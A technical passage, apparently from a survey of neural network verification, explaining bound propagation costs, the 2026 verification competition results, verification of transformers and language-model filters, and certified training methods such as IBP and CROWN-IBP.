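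Memory can limit the backward pass before running time does. The coefficient matrix has a row for every neuron being bounded and a column for every neuron in the layer the pass has reached. For two layers of 1,000 neurons, the matrix holds a million numbers and takes 4 megabytes. For two layers of 100,000 neurons, it takes 40 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes on the GPU that most entrants used in the 2026 competition. A verifier can bound the neurons in smaller groups, which reduces the memory but not the number of multiplications. Convolutional layers also help, because each neuron depends only on a small patch of the previous layer, so most coefficients are zero at first. The patch grows with each step towards the input, so fewer coefficients are zero in earlier layers.

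### Ways to do less work

The simplest way to reduce the work is to skip neurons that IBP has already proved stable, since their lines are exact. In the deeper version of the running example, IBP bounds z3 in [0, 4] and z4 in [−2, 2], so only z4 needs a backward pass. If a tenth of a layer's neurons remain unstable, the coefficient matrix for that layer's pass has a tenth of the rows, and the pass takes a tenth of the computation. Skipping stable neurons tends to help less in deep networks, where IBP's intervals widen and fewer neurons can be proved stable.

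A verifier can also stop the substitution early, as Singh and colleagues suggested. If every pass in the ten-layer example stops after at most three steps, the number of matrix products for the lower bounds falls from 45 to 24. With a fixed limit, the total grows in proportion to the depth rather than to its square. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues proposed a relaxed version of CROWN that shortens the substitution to handle larger networks.

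CROWN-IBP takes all the hidden bounds from IBP and runs a single backward pass from the margins, as in the third row of the table. In the deeper running example, the output's upper bound is still 5.5, but usually the bounds are looser.

Most verifiers use an existing library for bound propagation. auto_LiRPA, a Python library, handles general computation graphs, including networks with convolutions, skip connections, recurrent layers and attention. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, are built on it. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a C++ implementation of α-CROWN, which is easier to build into verifiers written in languages other than Python. Luna runs IBP first, starts backward passes only from unstable neurons, and creates adjustable slopes only for those neurons. On the 2025 competition benchmarks it supports,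 its bounds were at least as tight as auto_LiRPA's and its overall running time was lower. However, it covers fewer operations and does not yet support softmax, which transformers need.

### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition tests these methods under time limits. In 2026, its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties in total. Each tool ran on a rented cloud machine, and its developers could choose one with or without a GPU at the same cost. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 properties counted as much as one with 1,080. The table shows the top five tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

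| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the properties. It had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The top eight tools in 2026 all ran on machines with a GPU.

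The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines established techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes, and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that may be new. It settled only 56 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN and had no incorrect results in the main track. Both developers know the field well. They also work on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh. Vibecheck's result suggests that specialists can now build a competitive verifier without years of programming.

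### Why the parameter count misleads

The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. The next table covers nine of the benchmarks. "Inputs" is the number of input values that may vary, and the last two columns count only proofs, not counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
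|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 68 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 161 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 54 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 | 121 | 120 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 0 | 0 |
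| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 139 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network, but fewer than two thirds of those for transformers with about a two-thousandth as many parameters. Of the 209 properties it failed to settle, 77 belonged to these transformers, and nearly all the others concerned image networks.

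The VGG-16 result depends heavily on which properties the benchmark contains. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each. The other three took it about 18 minutes each, close to the average time limit of 20 minutes, and vibecheck was the only other tool to prove any of them. Verifying some properties of a 138-million-parameter network therefore does not mean a tool can verify the network at the perturbation sizes common in robustness research.

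Small perturbations make large networks manageable because they leave most neurons stable. Another benchmark tests whether classifiers with up to 7.4 million parameters still recognise an object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 properties. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input range directly. Many of their weights are also zero.

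Unstable neurons can make verification harder even if the network's function doesn't change. The designers of the ReluSplitter benchmark rewrite networks so that they compute the same outputs with more unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron is always on, with z between 1 and 3. It outputs z, which we can also write as

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

Both new neurons are unstable, so a verifier now has to relax two ReLUs where it could previously use an exact linear function. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck still settled all 120 properties in this benchmark, which includes some of the original networks, but SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true ones.

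No tool proved any of the 45 properties for the binary traffic-sign networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and did not resolve the other nine. These networks round values to −1 or +1, and the jump between those two values is much harder to enclose between two lines than a ReLU.

### How far bounds get without splitting

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns no answer if none of them settles the property. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. An attack was therefore enough to find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed more than CROWN and α-CROWN bounds.

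On the malware classifiers, branch and bound added only one proof to SuperSimple's 120. Ladner and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may have become too easy to reveal differences between modern verifiers. SuperSimple proved none of the drone controller's properties, although that network has only 275 parameters. These properties cover large regions of possible states rather than tiny neighbourhoods of one input, so the relaxations are loose.

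The comparison understates what bounds can do. The designers of the Tiny ImageNet benchmark removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, which helps explain the zero in the table. They did the same for the vision transformers and for CIFAR-100, where SuperSimple also proved nothing. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so it could do less within the time limits.

### Transformers

The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, and classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 200 properties let each pixel value change by up to 1/255. ACT reported proofs for all of them, typically in about a second each, although it came tenth overall and no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark contains few or no false properties, so it would probably not expose an unsound verifier.

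Attention is difficult for backward bounds because it multiplies values that all depend on the input. An attention score is the sum of products of a "query" and a "key", two vectors that the network computes from its input. The simplest such product is x·x, with x between −1 and 1. The earlier linear bound for products gives x·x ≥ −2x − 1, and the corresponding bound from the upper limits gives x·x ≥ 2x − 1. The best mixture of the two is their average, −1, so even for this product these bounds are 1 below the true minimum of 0.

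Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* by keeping such products as quadratic terms. They tested their method and auto_LiRPA's CROWN on a small transformer, checking whether the same token always receives the most attention. Their method certified 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points more cases than CROWN, depending on the perturbation size, and matched the upper limit set by attacks.

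The same researchers report certificates for the whole of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They approximate its stack of layers by one linear function around the given input and add a margin for the approximation error. They estimate that error from samples and double the estimate for safety. Sampling can still miss the worst case, so the result is weaker than a proof, although Zhang and colleagues call their certificates sound. They found no counterexamples in 450 checks, 150 of them on GPT-2. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per input. Attacks showed that at most 90.9% of cases could be certified.

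These tests allow only very small perturbations, in which the attacker may change the numbers that represent each token by up to ε. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest alternative, so a certificate at that size does not cover changing even one word.

### Verifying parts of a language system

Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to full language models, so they check parts of them instead. Researchers often interpret a language model through simpler networks that imitate individual layers. To find how far such a network can deviate from the original, Ladner and Althoff connect the two in parallel, subtract their outputs and bound the difference over a set of perturbed inputs. On GPT-2, they found substantial deviations that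 grew in later layers. For one layer, retraining the simpler network with verification in mind reduced the proven maximum deviation by about 90%.

In principle, a verifier could combine such checks into a proof for the whole model if it could show that every output of one block lies within the set of inputs it has checked for the next. Ladner and Althoff have not yet shown this. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, for instance, the set they checked was about five times too small.

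Another option is to verify a small filter that screens the inputs to a language model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark contains two filters, one that detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine and one that detects medical questions. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a vector, and the filter then classifies it from 30 numbers using a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs.

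To define a property, the benchmark's designers take a sentence and generate variations with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing. They compute a vector for each and draw the smallest box that contains all the vectors. The filter has to classify every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 1,080 properties within the 20-second limit for each, proving 418 and disproving 662.

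A proof here covers the filter but not Sentence-BERT. If someone rephrases the sentence in a way the designers did not generate, its vector may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A counterexample is a point in the box, but it may not correspond to any real sentence.

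## How do bounds stand in for the worst-case attack during training?

The verification methods described so far take the network's weights as fixed. Training can use the same bounds to choose the weights, so that the finished network is robust and a verifier can prove it.

### The largest loss over the perturbation set

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the margins m1, m2 and so on between the correct class and each rival, it is

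L = ln(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …)

Robust training replaces the loss at each training input with the largest loss over the perturbation set around it:

minimise over the weights: average over training examples of ( max over x in the perturbation set of L(x) )

The outer minimisation is ordinary training. The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the smallest margin. With a single rival class, computing one is the same problem as computing the other, because the loss is largest where the margin is smallest.

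Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues proposed it in 2018, estimates the maximum loss over the perturbation set with a PGD attack. The attack repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and clips any coordinate that leaves the set. Training then updates the weights to reduce the loss at the final input. No input in the set can have a loss above the maximum, so this loss is a lower bound on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that minimising a lower bound does not guarantee a small maximum.

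Classical certified training instead minimises an upper bound, which it computes from neuron bounds. If the upper bound is small, the maximum must be small too. In the running example with two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which gives:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean input (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Backward bound | −0.5 | 0.974 |
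| IBP | −1.5 | 1.701 |

The loss PGD finds depends on where it starts. From (0.5, 0), where both neurons are on, it follows the gradient to the edge x1 = 1 and finds the true worst loss of 0.474. From (−0.5, 0), where both are off, the gradient is zero, so PGD stays there and returns 0.079. *Certified Training* (2022) compares attacks and IBP with exact solutions for 100 test images, and notes that stronger attacks generally come closer to the true value but never exceed it.

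### From margin bounds to a loss bound

Suppose a verifier has computed lower bounds b1, b2 and so on for the margins. Then m1 ≥ b1 at every input in the perturbation set, so e^(−m1) ≤ e^(−b1), and the same holds for the other rivals. The logarithm is an increasing function, so

max L ≤ ln(1 + e^(−b1) + e^(−b2) + …)

To compute the right-hand side, we give the usual loss function a score of 0 for the correct class and −b for each rival. Wong and Kolter proved that this works for any loss that never falls when a rival's score rises and doesn't change when we add the same number to every score.

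If the result is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the exponentials sum to less than 1, so every b is positive and the network is provably robust at that input. In the running example, the true worst loss is below this threshold but both upper bounds are above it.

With three or more classes, the loss bound can be too high even if every margin bound is exact. Suppose the margins over two rival classes are 1 + x and 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Each margin can fall to 0, but not at the same input. The largest actual loss is ln(2 + e^(−2)), or about 0.76, while setting both margins to 0 gives a bound of ln 3, or about 1.10. This doesn't affect certification, which checks each rival separately.

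### Does a bound find the worst perturbation?

A bound limits the harm that the worst perturbation can do, but it doesn't identify that perturbation. The backward pass also produces a linear function of the input, and the input that minimizes this function is a candidate for the worst case. In the running example, the function is 0.5 − x1, which is smallest at x1 = 1. This happens to be the true worst case, since the margin is 0.5 everywhere on that edge.

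The candidate can also be completely wrong. If f = ReLU(z) − z/2, with z = x1 + x2 again, and the margin is f − 0.1, then the margin is negative at z = 0, so harmful inputs exist. With slope 1, the lower bound is z/2 − 0.1, which is smallest at x1 = x2 = −1. The real margin there is 0.9, its largest value in the square.

Verifiers often test candidates because each test takes only one pass through the network. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) uses these candidates to look for counterexamples during branch and bound, and also runs conventional attacks. Each new case has its own linear function and therefore its own candidate. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the search ends if a candidate is a real counterexample.

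*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced BaB-Attack, which is built around branch-and-bound search. It searches over patterns of active and inactive neurons, using bound propagation on a GPU, instead of following gradients through the input space. It found adversarial examples where conventional attacks had failed. Zhang said in a talk that no verifier could prove the hard test cases, and neither AutoAttack nor a 1,000-step PGD attack with 500 restarts could break them. BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN.

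A bound's slope can also guide an ordinary attack. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) encloses the output between two parallel linear functions, as Fast-Lin does, and uses their slope in place of the gradient. In the running example, these functions are x1 and x1 + 2 over the whole square. Their slope points towards x1 = 1 even from (−0.5, 0), where PGD gets stuck.

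The slope of a loose bound can point in the wrong direction, so the attack computes the slope over a small region around the current input. It enlarges this region until the bounds no longer prove the region safe, or until the radius reaches half of ε. After several such steps, the attack switches to PGD to search for the exact worst input nearby. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on three adversarially trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3.

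| Network | PGD | Attack guided by bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 512 neurons | 39.2% | 56.2% |
| Five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| Convolutional, trained by Madry and colleagues | 7.2% | 11.6% |

The two attacks had equal time on the first two networks. For two other images, PGD found no adversarial examples from 100,000 random starting points, but the guided attack succeeded from more than half of them.

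These stronger attacks could replace PGD in adversarial training, but they would still give only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and they are slow. On a small MNIST network, Wang and colleagues needed about 15.5 hours to reach 80% accuracy under attack, 47 times as long as with PGD. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on that loss.

### How the gradient reaches the weights

Since the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, gradient descent can reduce the loss bound just as it reduces an ordinary loss.

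To see the effect, replace the weight of x2 in the running example with an adjustable number w, so that z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2. For w between 0 and 1, the smallest margin is:

| Calculation | Smallest margin | Proves the property if |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | – |
| Backward bound | 0.5 − w | w is below 0.5 |
| IBP | 0.5 − 2w | w is below 0.25 |

Gradient descent on either bound reduces w, which brings the bound closer to the true value. The true worst case doesn't change, so here training makes the network easier to verify without making it more robust. Adversarial training doesn't push w below 1, because the worst-case loss would stay the same. This helps explain why a network can resist attacks and still be nearly impossible to verify. But reducing w also makes the network less sensitive to x2, which may carry useful information.

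The gradient also has to pass through the bounds on the hidden neurons. In this example, the backward bound comes from z3 ≤ x1 + 1 + w, where 1 + w is the sum of the constants in the two upper lines. Those constants depend on w only through l and u. If we treated l and u as fixed numbers, the gradient with respect to w would be zero and training would leave w unchanged.

### Why ε starts small

At ε = 0, the perturbation set contains only the training input, so the robust loss equals the ordinary loss. As ε grows, the upper bound rises further above the true worst-case loss. In the original running example, the smallest margin around (0, 0) is 2.5 − 2ε, while IBP gives 2.5 − 4ε. At ε = 0.1, the true worst-case loss is 0.096 and the IBP bound is 0.116. At ε = 1, they are 0.474 and 1.701.

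Deep networks make the gap much larger. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. At each layer, IBP has to enclose the rotated square in a new upright box with sides √2 times as long. After ten layers the box is 32 times as wide, although rotation doesn't change the size of the real set.

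With random initial weights and the full ε, the loss bound can be so loose that reducing it doesn't lead to a useful classifier. Starting with a small ε lets the network learn to classify first, then adapt its weights as ε increases. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual increase essential for IBP training. Without it, none of their MNIST networks for ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the same as predicting the digit 1 for every test image.

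The speed at which ε rises also matters. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times as fast as Gowal and colleagues had, IBP training no longer converged on a small MNIST network. They fixed this by adding the squared widths of the intervals in every layer to the loss, so that training also directly narrows the bounds in hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the extra term lowered the verified error after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) by more than 20 percentage points. The final errors were similar to those of ordinary IBP training, so the main benefit was faster and more reliable convergence.

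### Wong and Kolter: training with backward bounds

In 2018, Wong and Kolter used their backward bounds for both the hidden neurons and the margins, and trained on the resulting loss bound alone. For MNIST, they raised ε from 0.05 to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs, because some networks got stuck if training began at 0.1. The table compares their method with ordinary training. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, SVHN photographs of house numbers, and the activity dataset smartphone measurements of people's movements.

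| Dataset and ε | Ordinary: clean error | Ordinary: PGD error | Robust: clean error | Robust: PGD error | Robust: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.07% | 81.68% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 9.36% | 81.85% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| Activity, 0.05 | 4.95% | 63.82% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 16.01% | 83.43% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

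The only comparable guarantee for MNIST at the time was a verified error of 35%. The small gaps between the last two columns mean the bounds had become fairly tight on the trained networks. For the ordinary networks, the same bounds gave a verified error of 100% on all three image datasets. Few neurons remained unstable in the robust MNIST network, which makes the bounds tighter and faster to compute.

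However, the clean error on Fashion-MNIST more than doubled. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter considered training on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger images, infeasible without further shortcuts.

They also considered simple layer-by-layer intervals, essentially IBP, but concluded that such bounds were of little use for robust classification. On a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, one output's true range was 1.81 to 1.85, but the intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47.

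### IBP training

Later that year, Gowal and colleagues showed that these loose intervals could train better networks than the tighter backward bounds. Their loss combines the ordinary loss with the one from the IBP margins:

κ · L(clean input) + (1 − κ) · L(IBP margin bounds)

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. After a short warm-up, κ falls to 0.5 or 0 while ε rises to its target. On MNIST, this takes 10,000 of the 60,000 training steps. The target is often larger than the ε used in the final test, because the resulting networks generalise better.

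The next table compares IBP with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, made faster by random projections. The verified errors come from an exact solver with a time limit, so neither method gains an advantage from being checked with its own bounds.

| Dataset and ε | Successor: clean error | Successor: verified error | IBP: clean error | IBP: verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
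| MNIST, 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

IBP's advantage is largest for large perturbations. Some of it comes from speed, which let the researchers train a larger network than the successor could handle. IBP also did better on networks of equal size, except on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation of 2/255. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the last IBP result had required an additional loss from PGD attacks. Without that loss, the verified error was 72.91%, still lower than the successor's.

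On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the successor. IBP was faster than adversarial training because each of the seven PGD steps in adversarial training needs its own forward and backward pass.

Training had adapted the networks to the loose bounds. For the MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP alone gave a verified error of 8.21%, almost the same as the exact solver's 8.05%. Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, it had a verified error of 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the 1,000 classes. Its clean error was 84.04%, while ordinary training gave 48.84%, so training for the guarantee removed most of the network's accuracy.

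### CROWN-IBP

IBP bounds are very loose at the start of training but become tight by the end. To help with the early stage, CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds backward margin bounds computed from IBP's bounds on the hidden layers. Each training step takes a weighted average of these backward bounds and IBP's own margin bounds, where the mixing weight is the share given to the backward bounds. The average goes into the same loss as in IBP training, with κ weighting the clean part.

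The average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the running example, a mixing weight of 0.5 gives a margin of −1 and a loss of 1.313.

The mixing weight normally falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, so the method ends as pure IBP training. Zhang and colleagues found that the backward bounds were much tighter than the IBP bounds when ε began to rise, but the difference shrank almost to zero as the network adapted to IBP. The backward bounds therefore keep the loss in a useful range early in training, until the IBP bounds are tight enough to use alone.

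CROWN-IBP avoids the backward passes for hidden layers that made Wong and Kolter's training slow. On a small network, even the faster successor to their method took eight times as long as CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. Both methods used the same network and three schedules for κ.

| κ during training | IBP: clean error | IBP: verified error | CROWN-IBP: clean error | CROWN-IBP: verified error |
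|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 59.41% | 71.22% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| From 1 to 0.5 | 49.01% | 72.68% | 45.47% | 69.55% |
| From 1 to 0 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 55.27% | 67.76% |

CROWN-IBP has lower errors in every row. Keeping some weight on the clean loss improves clean accuracy but slightly raises the verified error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 7.02%, compared with 8.21% for Gowal and colleagues' network. It was also more reliable across a range of smaller networks, especially when ε rose quickly.

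For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept the mixing weight at 1 throughout, so that training used only the backward bounds, because these had worked better than IBP at this small radius. Verified error was 46.03%, compared with 55.88% for IBP. At larger radii they moved to IBP because training with backward bounds alone seemed to restrict the weights too much.

A network trained with IBP can have a much higher verified error under a different bound. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and checked it at ε = 0.3. The verified error was 10.68% with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN, which is usually the tighter method. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) traced this gap to the rule CROWN uses to choose its lines, and proved that with suitable lines its bounds are never looser than IBP's.

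## Why do tighter bounds often train worse networks, and what works better?

Speed explains only part of IBP's success in training, since IBP also beat backward bounds in most tests where both used the same architecture. To find out why, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained networks of equal size with five different relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021).

### Five relaxations on the same networks

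Three of the five are the familiar IBP, CROWN and Fast-Lin. The fourth uses CROWN-IBP's backward margin bounds throughout training, without the usual switch to IBP. The fifth, hBox, encloses each unstable ReLU's output in the interval [0, u], as IBP does, but keeps exact linear expressions for everything else.

Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness by certifying a normally trained MNIST network with each relaxation, plotting certified accuracy against ε, and taking the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, at ε = 0.3 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for the other two. "Dense" networks have no convolutional layers.

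| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion-MNIST, dense | Fashion-MNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP bounds | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
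| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, gave the best result in five of the six columns. But hBox did worse than the CROWN-IBP bounds in four columns despite being looser, so tightness alone does not determine the order.

The hBox results show that the problem lies in the optimisation. On any given network, hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies, so it would certify at least 74.0% of the images on the dense MNIST network trained with IBP. Training with hBox bounds reached only 57.0%, even though weights that achieve at least 74.0% exist. Jovanović and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never give a worse result. Gradient descent is not a perfect optimiser, and they identified two properties of the tighter bounds that make optimisation harder.

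### Bounds that jump

A small example shows the first property, discontinuity. Take one input x between −1 and 1, an adjustable number w, and the output

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

The neuron's pre-activation bounds are l = w − 1 and u = w + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the neuron can be off, so the true minimum of y is 1.

CROWN sets the slope of the lower line by comparing u with −l. If w is just below zero, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is just above zero, the slope is 1, so y is at least x + w + 1, which has a minimum of w. The bound therefore drops abruptly from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. Fast-Lin's slope is (w + 1)/2, which changes gradually with w and gives a lower bound of (w² + 1)/2.

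| w | −0.5 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True minimum and IBP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 |
| CROWN | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose we train w to raise CROWN's bound, starting from w = 0.1. The gradient there is +1, so training increases w, and the bound reaches 1 only when w does. Moving w slightly below zero would also raise the bound to 1, but the gradient measures only how the bound changes near the current w, so it doesn't reflect the jump at zero.

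hBox has jumps too, at the point where a neuron becomes stable. Take two identical copies of the neuron above and subtract one output from the other, so that the true difference is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox gives each the interval [0, w + 1], and the lower bound on the difference is −(w + 1). This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both neurons become always on, hBox uses their exact expressions, which cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

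Jovanović and colleagues proved that IBP and Fast-Lin bounds never jump as a network's weights change gradually. Bounds from the other relaxations can jump, and a large network has many neurons where this can happen. When they gradually shifted the first-layer weights of a five-layer MNIST network, the bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP all jumped, CROWN's most often.

### Bounds that bend

Fast-Lin's bound has no jumps, so jumps can't explain its poor results. In the example, the bound is quadratic in w, whereas IBP bounds are piecewise linear. This difference grows quickly with depth because the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two quantities that depend on the weights, and adding many such ratios with different denominators produces a ratio of high-degree polynomials.

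Jovanović and colleagues call this property sensitivity. They shift the first-layer weights by an amount δ along the gradient, write the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in δ, and find the highest degree that can occur. For a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons each, their formulas give:

| Relaxation | Highest possible degree |
|---|---|
| IBP, hBox | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP bounds | 20,100 |
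| Fast-Lin, CROWN | 60,000 |

These are worst-case limits, and the real function may be much simpler. But high-degree functions can have many local optima, where gradient descent gets stuck. In one test, Fast-Lin's bound was tighter than IBP's at every point along the search direction, but gradient descent on it still stopped at a poor local optimum. Gradient descent on IBP's bound reached a better value.

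Every relaxation in the comparison except IBP has at least one of these two defects, which fits the results but doesn't prove that the defects caused them. A more controlled experiment supports the claim that jumps hurt training. When the researchers loosened IBP by widening every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0%. In other versions, the widening varied between 0 and 1 and jumped repeatedly as the bounds changed, so the bounds were always at least as tight as in the first version. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with the fewest jumps but 57.0% with a thousand times as many.

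Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but none of the modifications they tried outperformed IBP. For example, giving every unstable neuron slope 1 removes CROWN's jumps but creates a new one when a neuron becomes always off. Using slope 1 for those neurons as well removes that jump but makes the bounds much looser. Both changes gave worse results than CROWN.

### What IBP training does to a network

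IBP bounds are easy to optimise, but a network has to change a lot before they become tight. Every weight widens the intervals, whatever its sign. Shrinking all weights by the same factor doesn't help because, ignoring biases, the margin shrinks along with the intervals. Training has to remove the weights that widen the intervals but contribute little to the margin, as it did with w in the earlier modification of the running example.

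It can also switch neurons off. A neuron that is off for the whole perturbation set outputs exactly 0, so it adds no width to later intervals. Lyu and colleagues observed that most neurons switch off this way during IBP and CROWN-IBP training, and suggested that this limits what the network can represent. They designed a replacement for the ReLU that keeps a greater variety of neurons in use, and it improved on the best verified errors of the time.

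Mao and colleagues showed how much requiring exact IBP bounds restricts a network of two linear layers. Each path from an input through a hidden neuron to an output has a weight equal to the product of the two weights along it. IBP is exact only if all paths between the same input and output have weights of the same sign, so that they don't cancel. In the running example without its ReLUs, the two paths from x2 to z3 have weights 1 and −1, so IBP is not exact.

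The condition also restricts how the outputs can differ from each other. If no weight is zero, a network with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 input-output effects, but only 19 of their signs can be chosen freely. For instance, IBP can't be exact if one output rises with both x1 and x2 while another rises with x1 and falls with x2.

Mao and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this condition by dividing the true width of the output range by the width IBP computes, for very small perturbations. A ratio of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 2/255, the ratio was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training. Clean accuracy was lower with IBP training, at 63.0% compared with 81.2% for adversarial training.

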